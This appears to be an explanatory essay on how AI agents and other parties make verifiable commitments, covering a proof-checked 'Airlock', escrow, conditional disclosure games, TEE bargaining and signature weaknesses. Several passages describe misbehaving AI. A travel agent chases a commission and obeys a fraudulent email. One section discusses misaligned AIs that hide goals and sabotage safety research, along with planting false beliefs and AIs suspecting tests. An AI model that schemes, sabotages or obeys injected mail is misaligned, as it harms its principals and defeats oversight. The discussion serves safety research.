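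In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Some clauses of the contract must hold at every moment. The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros in total, including fees. It may send the family's passport only to the consulate. It may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by an agreed "expert", a particular AI model with a fixed prompt that judges photos and reviews. The Airlock holds another 300 euros in escrow, separate from the travel budget, as the agency's fee. The agency gets this money once all three nights are booked and confirmed and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

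Each tool comes with a model, which lists every situation that could arise while the tool runs, including failures and changes from outside. Write C(s) for "situation s satisfies the clauses" and D(s, s′) for "a call that starts in s may pass through s′". For every situation s that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove that

D(s, s′) implies C(s′), for every s′.

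It must also prove that at least one such s′ exists. Otherwise a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because there would be nothing to check. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. The agent writes the proof in the formal language Lean, and a small program checks it. Since prices and clocks move while the agent works on the proof, the proof must also allow for a set number of the Airlock's own routine steps before the call runs.

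For the budget, the proof is arithmetic. If the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to make a booking that could cost up to q, it has to show that 900 + q is at most 2,000. The Airlock counts all of q before it instructs the payment provider, so a late charge can't push spending over the budget. The family doesn't need to set a limit for each night or foresee every way of overspending. The agent chooses the amounts and their order, and it has to find the proof, which is harder than checking one.

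Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with an untrustworthy agent. It first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the Airlock records each verdict. It then finds Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for 900 euros. Later, an email claiming to be from the visa office asks the agent to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent believes the email, but the call fails because the address isn't the consulate's. When the agent tries to collect the fee before the visa has come through, that call fails too. None of these checks requires the Airlock to detect that the agent is greedy or that the email is fraudulent.

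The main theorem covers every possible agent, including one that an attacker has taken over:

- From the start of the contract until it closes, the protection that the clauses describe holds at every moment.
- If the agency collects the escrow, the agent had achieved the goal when the payment began.
- The contract ends without success only if one of the agreed conditions for that has occurred, such as a refused visa.
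- If the contract has a deadline, the payment or the refund begins by then.

The proof shows that the contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses and that every permitted action preserves them, so they always hold. Ciliberto and colleagues also used the proof assistant Lean to check their results.

The theorem rests on seven assumptions. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, and the Airlock must run as described. The Airlock must start the contract only when the clauses hold, and keep them true between the agent's actions. The tools' models must cover everything that can happen during a call. The Airlock's records must continue to match the outside world. The clauses must express what the parties want to protect. The agent must be able to act only through the Airlock. None of these assumptions depends on the agent's intentions, so the parties can check an Airlock and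 its tools once and then use them with any agent.

The assumptions about tools are likely to cause the most trouble in practice. The Airlock can verify that a booking confirmation came from the booking service, but the confirmation may still be false, or the hotel may cancel the next day. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties list each such assumption before signing and record who answers for it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the family gets a holiday, because an agent that can't find its proofs in time will book nothing, even though it breaks no rules. Ciliberto and colleagues leave measurements of how often that happens, and of what the system costs to run, to future work.

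### The mechanism and its surroundings

The parties can inspect an escrow program or an Airlock, but its effect also depends on its surroundings, which they mostly have to take on trust.

Mechanisms do fail. In 2016 attackers used a bug in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum ledger, to drain about $50 million. Proof checkers have bugs too. Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for them, and it found seven ways to make Rocq, a well-known proof checker, accept a proof of something false. The developers have since fixed them, and the search found no such flaw in Lean's official checker. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring several independent checkers to accept a proof, so that a false one gets through only if every checker is faulty.

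A commitment can fail because of its surroundings even when its mechanism works perfectly. In 2022 the cryptocurrency TerraUSD, which was meant to stay at one dollar, collapsed along with its sister currency Luna, wiping out about $45 billion in under a week. The software had no bug, but its design relied on traders' confidence, and they lost it. People can also override the mechanism. After the attack on The DAO, the Ethereum community changed the ledger to give investors their money back. A program that a community can override in this way binds a party only as long as the community allows it.

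Copies of an agent can escape a commitment that binds the original. An Airlock controls only the agent inside it, and the agent's owner may be running the same model elsewhere. No copy of B can touch the 100 in escrow, but if B has promised not to bid against A in other markets, it would have to prove that no copy of it is bidding anywhere, which is as hard as proving that it has no other debts. The travel contract avoids this problem for the passport because the Airlock sends the document straight to the consulate and the agent never sees its contents. Similarly, A's promise to erase B's data means little if A has already been able to copy the data, but much more if the data never left a TEE.

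Successors raise a similar difficulty. Suppose B promises to buy capacity for 100 a month over three years. The total is 3,600, but B has only 730, so it could put at most seven months' payments in escrow. Beyond that, A depends on B's owner, who may replace B with a cheaper agent or go out of business. The two sides could instead keep one month's payment in escrow at all times, and A could stop work whenever B failed to renew it. A would then never work unpaid, but it could still lose money if it had bought machines that take three years to pay for themselves.

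An agent can also follow every clause of its contract while serving someone else's interests. If Hotel Belvedere had scored 7, the travel agent could have booked it for the commission, even if a better and cheaper hotel was next door. The hotel could also write its description to get a higher score from the model that rates it. A contract could require the agent to compare prices, or to give the expert only independent reviews, but the family would have to think of these terms before signing.

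Badly written terms can defeat the purpose of a contract. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract for a family trip that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't say that their dates and destinations must match. Every booking could pass every check and still leave the family with a useless trip. An honest human agent would probably notice, but software that looks for the cheapest way to satisfy the clauses may well find this gap. One remedy they suggest is a drafting agent that searches for outcomes the contract allows but the client would hate, and shows them to the client before anyone signs. Templates that many people have already used would also help.

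A and B's deal is fairly safe from all this because it is a single payment for a job that a chip can attest to. The more a promise concerns an agent's general conduct over a long period, the more it depends on the surroundings.

### Promises between people and AI systems

Promises between an AI company and its own AI system are an extreme case. *Making deals with early schemers*, a post by Stastny and co-authors at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers an AI that secretly has goals its developers didn't intend. The AI is too weak to have a real chance of seizing power, and it expects a more capable successor, perhaps with different goals, to replace it soon. It might accept payment to admit that it has these goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report security holes. The developers would then learn of the danger before building a more powerful system.

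The post starts from Fearon's explanations for war, which include private information and the inability to commit, and concludes that the central bottleneck is whether humans can make credible commitments. An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't sue a company that refuses to pay. A company can offer more to make up for the doubt. For example, an AI that would accept a guaranteed 100 should ask for 400 if it thinks it has a one in four chance of being paid. This works only up to a point, and an offer that is too generous may look like a trick.

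The AI's side of the bargain is also hard to verify, because nobody can check today whether it has stopped sabotaging its work. Stastny and co-authors therefore propose that the company pay into a foundation whose trustees would have a duty to pursue the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow, perhaps for years, until investigators with better tools could establish from stored records whether the AI had kept its word. This resembles the deal between A and B, except that a future investigation replaces the delivery receipt. But the AI has to trust the trustees, the investigators and whoever governs them by then, and no program can make all of those people keep the agreement.

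*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that the commitment problem is more tractable than this suggests. Developers could favour deals in which the AI does something they can verify at once, such as showing how it cheated on a test, and immediately gets a payment that nobody can take back. Neither side then has to rely on a long-term promise. According to the post, other obstacles may matter just as much. A company may lack the authority to offer what the AI wants, or the two sides may have too little to gain from a deal.

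Immediate payment helps only if the AI can tell that it has happened. Developers choose an AI's training data and can control everything it sees when it runs. They routinely test it in invented situations, so an AI that receives an offer has good reason to suspect that the offer is a test. Signatures alone don't solve this. A could check the custodian's signature because it had the custodian's real public key and could trust its own computer, but an AI may have learned the key from data its developer selected, and may check the signature with a tool whose answer its developer can change.

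*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* offers some hope based on the AI's own expertise. An AI that does useful AI research must have mostly accurate beliefs about the field, including about how well people can plant false beliefs in an AI. It could then judge whether faking the evidence for a deal would cost its developer more than paying. But the post acknowledges that no current AI has a source of information that is safe from its developer. Training on tens of thousands of invented documents can already implant plausible falsehoods at moderate cost. The post suggests that developers consider halting some of this research, but they use similar techniques to keep AIs from noticing when they are being tested, and they need those tests to find out whether an AI is dangerous.

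A company could instead reserve special markers for statements in which it never lies. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes a special string of text for this purpose, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) works out how a company might use one. The company would train its models to recognise the markers, remove them from everything users type, and log each use. A compliance officer would publish a report every quarter. The draft allows false statements between the markers in a model's early training data, and in some security tests on models that know not to rely on them. The markers are not cryptographic proof of honesty, because the company can always put them around a lie. But lying between them would put the company's reputation at risk, and employees would have a clear rule whose violation they could report.

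A company can also build a record of paying. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in one version offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it take its objection to Fish. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can keep such a promise than that payment is what persuades an AI.

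It is also unclear who a deal like this binds. Forethought notes that it might be a model's weights, one running copy with a particular prompt, or a larger system made up of many copies. A copy that agrees to a deal in one conversation normally has no memory of it in the next. Stastny and co-authors suggest training the model on documents about the deal, so that every later copy knows its terms. Those copies would then have to trust their developer's account of what an earlier copy had agreed to.

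## Can disclosure be made to depend on a deal?

B can use a custodian or a zero-knowledge proof to prove that it has 100 without revealing the other 630. Sometimes, though, a party can't prove one fact without revealing others. A supplier that wants to prove its software is secure may have to show a customer the code, and the customer may then find a flaw that the supplier missed. An inventor who explains an invention well enough to get paid for it also explains how to copy it. True disclosures like these hurt the party that makes them because the other side can use the information outside the deal.

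A party may therefore stay silent even when it could prove that a deal makes sense. It needs conditional disclosure, which reveals the information only if the other side has bound itself to agreed conduct or made the deal. Escrow does something similar for money, since the buyer pays in advance but the seller receives the payment only on delivery. Information is harder to hold in escrow, because nobody can take it back once the other side has seen it.

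### An army with a weak point

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) analyses two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share. If country 2 refuses, they fight, and the winner takes all the territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak.

Suppose the territory is worth 1, fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. War is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 can offer 0.7, which either type would accept, and keep 0.3 for certain. Or it can offer 0.2, which only a weak country 2 would accept. Country 1 then keeps 0.8 if country 2 is weak, but gets a war worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if country 2 is strong. If country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance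 that country 2 is strong, the low offer is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66 on average. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 fights.

Write p_S and p_W for the chances that a strong and a weak country 2 would win, and c₁ and c₂ for the two sides' costs of war. Country 1 makes the low offer whenever it puts the chance of a strong army below

(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂),

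which is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, in this case.

A strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two places is its army's weak point. If country 1 launched a sneak attack on the weak point, it would gain 0.05 and country 2 would lose 0.15, but if it attacked the other place, it would lose 0.1. Without an inspection, country 1 would have to guess and would lose 0.025 on average, so it attacks neither. After an inspection, it would offer 0.7 and then attack the weak point, leaving country 2 with 0.55. Country 2 can get 0.7 by fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out. Strong and weak countries therefore both stay silent, country 1 learns nothing from their silence, and unravelling never starts.

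### Terms first, inspection second

Now suppose country 2 can admit the inspectors on condition that country 1 has already bound itself to cede 0.8 to a strong army and to leave the weak point alone. A strong country 2 then gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, country 1 gets 0.2 instead of 0.1, and nobody fights. These are the payoffs when country 2 is strong:

| Arrangement | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
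| War without inspection | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Inspection without conditions | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Inspection after country 1 has bound itself | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Proof of strength alone | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The terms must also cover the case where country 2 is weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton give each type a share equal to its chance of winning, so a weak country 2 gets 0.3. With the numbers used here, country 1 would then expect 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, which is less than the 0.66 it expects from its low offer. It would agree only under pressure, for instance if country 2 had committed to fighting otherwise, whatever its strength, because war with both types is worth only 0.50 to country 1. If the terms instead give a weak country 2 only the 0.2 it would have accepted anyway, country 1 expects 0.68 and would agree without being threatened.

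In the last row of the table, country 2 can prove its strength while keeping its weak point secret. Country 1 then offers a strong army 0.7, country 2 accepts, and country 1 can now infer weakness from silence. DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that conditional disclosure is unnecessary in this case. The peace is fragile, though, because country 1 keeps everything saved by avoiding war. A strong country 2 gets 0.7 whether it fights or accepts, so it would rather fight if the inspection lowers its payoff at all. Even with a selective proof, country 2 would do better to settle its share before proving anything.

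For software, a TEE might provide such a selective proof by running a checking program that releases only its verdict, if someone can write such a program. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to face the army's problem if they can prove something about themselves only by sharing their source code or the full weights of a network that lacks cleanly separated modules.

Being able to prove any true statement isn't always enough to avoid a fight. In another of their examples, a village at the foot of a mountain has warriors camped somewhere above it, and the higher the camp, the tougher the warriors. If war comes, the attacker will drop paratroopers as close to the camp as it can, while the villagers want them to land far from their houses. A village with a low camp therefore prefers to keep quiet, because an attacker that doesn't know where the camp is will aim for the middle of the possible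 locations, which is further from the houses than the camp is. But the attacker then doesn't know how strong the warriors are either, so the two sides may fight when a settlement would have been better for both. The village can't prove its strength without also revealing the camp's location, because strength depends on altitude.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also discuss a contest in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, as they might in lobbying. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium neither firm discloses its value v, each bids v²/2, and each gains 1/6 on average. Suppose instead that each firm disclosed its value on condition that the other did too and that whichever firm had the lower value bid nothing. The firm with the higher value could then win with a token bid, and each firm's average gain would double to 1/3.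 But if the bids go to an auctioneer, the auctioneer loses what the firms save, and most people would call the arrangement collusion.

### The general result

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, the published version of this work, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem about what such conditions can achieve. A folk theorem describes all the payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium in some class of games. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's games, every player submits a device, which can read the other devices before it decides what to do and to whom it will disclose its owner's type. A set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and interim individually rational.

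Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan produces them. The plan may depend on everyone's type and on a random signal that all the players can see, such as a coin toss.

A plan is interim individually rational if every type of every player expects at least as much from the plan as that type could secure while the other players punished it. The punishment may depend on the punishers' own types, but it must work without their knowing the type of the player they are punishing. "Interim" means that each player makes the comparison knowing its own type but not the others'.

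To prove that all such payoffs are possible, DiGiovanni and Clifton have every player submit a device that checks what the others submitted. If all the others submitted the agreed device, it discloses its player's type to them and carries out the plan. If one player didn't, it discloses the type only to those who did, and joins them in punishing that player. A player that submits something else learns nothing about the others' types and is punished. By the definition of interim individual rationality, that player cannot expect more than it would get under the plan, so it has no reason to deviate.

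Conversely, equilibrium payoffs must be interim individually rational. If they were not, then whatever the other devices did, some type of some player could do better by ignoring the plan and playing its best response. That type would switch to a device that does this, and the original payoffs would not come from an equilibrium.

Keeping types secret from a deviator matters because a player that knew the others' types could choose a better response to their punishment, and the threat might no longer deter it. For this reason, the earlier devices in a 2012 paper by Peters and Szentes, which disclosed unconditionally, could support fewer outcomes.

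Unlike Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, this one doesn't require incentive compatibility, so one type may stand to gain by posing as another. A weak country 2 would like the share that the plan gives a strong one, but the plan depends on what the inspectors find, not on what country 2 says. Refusing the inspection counts as a deviation and triggers the punishment. Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for devices that cannot verify types, where the payoffs must be incentive compatible.

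The theorem assumes that each player can prove its exact type, can read the other players' devices, and cannot replace its own after submitting it. It also assumes that all the players start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, will carry out a punishment even when it hurts them too, and have somehow agreed on one plan. That last assumption leaves out much of the bargaining, since country 1 and a strong country 2 can avoid war with any share between 0.7 and 0.9, and the theorem doesn't determine which. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor today's AI systems are this transparent, and they present the result as an ideal to work towards.

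A device that cooperates only with the agreed device also shares a weakness with IsMeBot, the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself: it rejects a program that behaves the same way but is written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's simulation method. Their program simulates the other program to see whether it discloses and how it acts, but with a small probability ε it discloses or cooperates without the full check. All simulations at the same depth share one random number, so they stop together and the process is certain to end, even with three or more players.

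A dishonest program can exploit the unconditional moves, but it gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 23% of that payoff if ε is 0.1 and 2% if ε is 0.01. Lowering ε makes the simulations longer, because they end only when two successive levels both draw a number below ε. This takes 110 levels on average if ε is 0.1 and 10,100 if ε is 0.01. Since each level can double the number of simulations, a practical version would have to store and reuse results.

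Reading another agent's code may also expose the secrets its device was supposed to guard. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and tell the agents outside only what the devices have decided to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything another agent's device withheld, the box deletes its contents.

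### When the information is what is for sale

Country 2 wanted a peaceful settlement, but its proof would also have revealed its secret weak point. An inventor has a worse problem, because the secret is what they are selling. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox". A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for free.

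Arrow notes that the paradox would disappear if the seller kept secure property rights in the use of the information. But he doubts that any law can fully protect something so intangible, since any productive use of information reveals at least part of it. Buyers may base their offers on the average value of similar information in the past. They then pay too much for bad ideas and too little for good ones, which gives inventors with good ideas a reason to leave the market.

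Non-disclosure agreements offer only limited protection. *NDAI*, a 2025 paper by Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, cites Dushnitsky and Shaver, who studied 1,600 start-ups and found that many never formed relationships with potential corporate investors, partly because founders feared imitation.

Selective proofs are less useful here than they were for B's reserves. A knew it needed to learn whether B could pay 100, but someone buying an invention may not know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and gets proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel. The buyer pays and receives an elephant, having never thought to ask how much water it drinks. Proofs can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, even proof that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

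### Bargaining inside a TEE

Stephenson and colleagues propose letting the buyer see everything, but only through an agent confined to a closed environment. In their model of the problem, an invention is worth ω, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the seller knows the figure. Without the buyer's investment, the seller can realise a share α₀ of that value. The buyer gets nothing without a deal and won't invest in an invention it hasn't seen, but it can use, without paying, whatever the seller shows it. The seller therefore shows nothing and keeps α₀ω, and the buyer gets 0.

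With a TEE, the two sides proceed as follows:

1. Each side sends an agent into the TEE. The seller's agent knows the invention, and the buyer's agent has a budget.
2. The seller's agent discloses the invention to the buyer's agent, which assesses it.
3. The agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller at the same time.
5. If either declines, the TEE deletes everything.

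*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) describes a program with the same rule and finds that language models don't reliably trust a valid attestation that they are running in such a place. If the agents do trust the attestation, the seller's agent has no reason to hold anything back.

The model assumes that the agents split the gains from the deal equally (the Nash bargaining solution, when one side can pay the other). The seller then receives α₀ω plus half of the remaining (1 − α₀)ω, which is a share θ = (1 + α₀)/2 of the invention's value. For example, if an invention is worth 0.5 and the seller could realise 40% of that alone (α₀ = 0.4), then without protection the seller gets 0.2 and the buyer gets nothing. In the TEE, θ is 0.7, so the buyer pays 0.35 and keeps 0.15, which leaves each side 0.15 better off. Stephenson and colleagues prove that, with a secure TEE and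 agents that make no mistakes, the only equilibrium is full disclosure and a sale at θω.

This result depends on the buyer's budget. The model has the buyer give its agent enough for the most valuable inventions, here 0.7, but no seller can get more than 0.4 alone. If sellers accept any price above what they could get alone, a buyer that gives its agent only 0.4 loses no deals, and its average gain rises from 0.15 to about 0.21 at the sellers' expense. Stephenson and colleagues recognise that a tight budget can work as a commitment to pay less. They suggest that the seller could disclose only part of the invention in response, or that the two sides could inspect the budget before they start. A proof that the agent holds at least 0.7, like B's proof of its reserves, would serve the same purpose as that inspection.

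A failed negotiation can also leak information. A buyer's agent that has seen the invention could time its refusal to signal something to its owner. The program can prevent this by reporting every failure at the same fixed time.

### How valuable a secret can a TEE protect?

A company that runs TEEs might break into one if the secret inside were valuable enough. Stephenson and colleagues therefore divide the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that any k of them could reconstruct it together but fewer than k could not. Suppose there is a probability p of detecting each break-in, independently of the others. If k providers collude, all of them escape detection with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and each then gets ω/k. With probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ somebody detects at least one break-in, and each provider pays a penalty C. Collusion doesn't pay if

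(1 − p)ᵏ × ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × C,

which means that the secret is safe as long as

ω ≤ k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With k = 3 and p = 0.3, all three escape with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The limit is 3 × 0.657/0.343, or about 5.7 times the penalty. (The paper arrives at the same formula, but its intermediate step uses pᵏ, the chance of detecting every break-in, which leads to a different one.)

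If a divisible invention is worth more than the limit, the seller can disclose a part worth no more than the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the invention is worth 0.5. The seller sells a part worth 0.3 for 0.21 and realises 40% of the remaining 0.2 alone, for a total of 0.29. That is less than the 0.35 it would get by selling the whole invention at the same rate, but more than the 0.2 it would realise without a sale.

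For a rough estimate in dollars, Stephenson and colleagues consider five cloud providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret. They put the chance of detecting a single break-in at 0.5%, but assume that conspiracies are easier to spot, which raises the chance of catching three colluding providers to 4.4%. They take the penalty to be the loss of a provider's entire TEE business, which they value at $7.5 billion. These figures give a limit of about $1 billion, or about $340 million without the assumption about conspiracies. The limit applies to everything the providers could steal at once, so a thousand inventions worth $10 million each would far exceed it. The calculation covers only dishonest providers, not outsiders who break into a TEE and have no such business to lose.

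### Agents that make mistakes

A buyer's agent may misjudge an invention or offer the wrong price. Stephenson and colleagues model this as a random error, uniformly distributed between −E and E. The seller's agent rejects offers below the agreed share, while offers above it make the buyer overpay, though a budget cap limits by how much. When the seller's share is 60%, the buyer still gains on average for any E up to 0.4 without a cap and up to 0.6 with one. For the 70% share in the earlier example, those limits are 0.3 and about 0.36. The average price in that example is 0.35, so with a cap the buyer can still gain on average when errors may be as large as the average price.

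Stephenson and colleagues describe this result as surprisingly robust, but it depends heavily on the seller's share, θ. If the errors range up to twice that share in either direction, the buyer's average gain is (6 − 11θ)/24. This is positive only when θ is below 6/11, which means the inventor could realise less than about 9% of the value alone.

Small errors also reduce the buyer's gain more than their size suggests. Half of all offers come out too low, and the seller's agent rejects them all, even those that are only slightly short. A buyer can avoid most of this loss by telling its agent to aim a little high. In the example with a 70% share and errors of up to 0.02, adding 0.02 to every offer raises the buyer's average gain from about 0.07 to about 0.13.

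In the model, the seller's mistakes are harmless to the buyer because the seller's agent can disclose less than the whole invention but never more. A real seller's agent, however, might persuade the buyer's agent to overvalue a poor idea. Such errors don't average out to zero, and the buyer cannot correct for them by a fixed amount because a more persuasive agent would cause larger ones. The budget still limits the damage. Stephenson and colleagues also acknowledge that errors may grow with the invention's complexity, which could cancel much of the benefit.

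### Forgetting on purpose

When the TEE deletes a failed negotiation, the buyer's agent in effect forgets what it saw. Game theorists normally assume that players remember everything they have seen and done. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) drop that assumption and let a player take an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. The other players can see the player take it. The player remembers taking it but never recovers the erased memories.

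The pill resolves Arrow's paradox if the buyer pays into escrow before inspecting the information. If the buyer likes the information, the seller gets the money. If not, the buyer takes the pill, forgets the information, and gets a refund. Because the buyer can't keep both the information and the money, it asks for a refund only when the information is worth less than the price.

People cannot prove that they have forgotten something, and an ordinary program might have kept a copy. Schlegel and Sun point out that an AI agent running in a TEE can credibly forget, because remote attestation shows that the program will delete what the agent learned and let no copy out. They cite measurements in which confidential computing slowed language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips by at most 7%.

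They also apply the idea to war. Each country sends a general to inspect the other's forces, the generals negotiate, and both then forget what they saw. This would be easier to enforce than country 1's earlier promise about the weak point, which required it to bind its whole army for as long as the weak point existed. With forgetting, country 1 only has to show that one inspector's memory is gone. It must still bind itself to the agreed share, and it can infer from a share of 0.8 that country 2 is strong, but it won't know where to attack.

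Forgetting can benefit one side at the other's expense. In another example from Schlegel and Sun, a shop sells the same customer one item a day for two days. The customer's value for the item is the same on both days and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers the first day, it learns from a purchase that the customer values the item highly, and it raises the price. The customer anticipates this and is reluctant to buy, so the shop charges only 0.3 on the first day, and only customers with values of at least 0.6 buy. On the second day it charges those customers 0.6 and everyone else 0.3. It earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. If it can forget the customer overnight, it charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 in total. But the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, so the two together are slightly worse off.

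The pill can also make a bargainer more stubborn. A carpet seller asks $10,000 for a rug that he values at $2,000, and a buyer who would pay up to $12,000 offers $4,000. Normally each pretends to be someone who never gives in, and they waste time until one concedes. A buyer who takes the pill keeps forgetting how long they have been haggling, and so never finds a new reason to give in. In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun construct, the seller sees this and accepts $4,000 at once. Both avoid the wait, but the buyer gets a much better price than under an even split. Only the buyer has the pill in this example. If the seller had one too, each would want to take it first, and the standoff might well return.

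## How can a signed attestation be forged or mislead?

Escrow programs, Airlocks and agents that forget are only as trustworthy as their attestations. An attacker can forge an attestation by breaking the signature scheme, stealing the signer's key or tampering with the chip that signs. A genuinely signed attestation can still mislead, because it may belong to another party, the issuer may have lied, or the party presenting it may have withheld less favorable evidence.

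### Broken mathematics

RSA signatures are secure only while nobody can factor very large numbers. Schnorr, DSA, ECDSA and EdDSA signatures, and the BBS+ signatures designed for anonymous credentials, rely on the difficulty of finding an exponent, such as the 7 behind B's public key of 13. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, and its owner could forge all of these signatures. Nobody has built one that large. NIST has standardised replacements, chiefly ML-DSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

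On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that unreleased Claude models found the results. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of structured lattice used in ML-DSA. For a lattice with k components of size n, the running time is roughly

n^(p(k) × log n),

where p(k) is a polynomial in k. As n grows, this rises much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and gains security by raising k, which makes the algorithm slower. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, estimates that forging even the weakest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need much less computation, and those are already far out of reach.

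The results also bear on FN-DSA, another lattice signature scheme. Ryan (2026) concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that neither scheme is broken but that cryptographers should reassess the strength of both. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. If the custodian signs each statement twice, once with ML-DSA and once with a scheme built only from hashes, and A requires both signatures, a forger has to break both schemes.

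A separate warning is more worrying for signatures in use today. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, that these were unrelated to the lattice papers, and that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. No official statement names the algorithms.

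Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. The conclusion is based on a list of algorithms that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, told operators to look for in their signatures and certificates. The list includes EdDSA, and ECDSA on any curve other than P-384 and P-521. That covers P-256, a very widely used 256-bit curve, but not RSA. The list alone is weak evidence, because the US government had not approved any of these algorithms for its national security systems, as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can include attacks too expensive for most criminals. In SMBlog's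 *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin also takes the advisory as a sign that some curves are no longer strong enough, and that AI has made no progress on factoring.

Signatures are therefore probably affected, although nobody outside a small circle can confirm it:

| Signature scheme | Large quantum computer | Lattice results | Weaknesses disclosed in December |
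|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-256, EdDSA on a 256-bit curve | Could forge it | No effect | Probably weaker than believed |
| ECDSA on P-384, RSA with 3,072 bits | Could forge it | No effect | NSA accepts it as a stopgap |
| ML-DSA | No practical attack known | Attack far too slow to use | No effect |

For short-lived statements, a weak signature scheme does less harm than a weak encryption scheme. A spy can store encrypted messages and read them years later, but a forged statement about B's balance works only while A still accepts the custodian's key. If the custodian switches to ML-DSA but A still accepts the old key, a forger can keep using the old key. Valsorda notes that authentication becomes secure only when the verifier no longer trusts any vulnerable key.

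Weak curves would also undermine many zero-knowledge proofs. If B could work out which power of g equals h in its Pedersen commitment, it could open the sealed 730 as 7,300, or prove that an empty account holds at least 100. Its earlier proofs would still keep its secrets hidden, because their secrecy doesn't depend on any computation being hard.

### A stolen key

A thief who copies the custodian's secret key can sign anything without breaking the cryptography. The custodian may not notice, since its own copy of the key still works. When it finds out, it has to revoke the key, and its honest customers then need new signed statements.

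The custodian can make theft harder by splitting the key among five machines so that signing requires any three of them. It can also limit the damage by using a different key each month. Neither measure helps if the thief can get the machines to sign false records in the normal way.

### Forged hardware attestations

With remote attestation, the signing key sits inside a chip that may belong to the party under suspicion. When A attests to what its own machines run, A also has physical access to the chip and could try to tamper with it.

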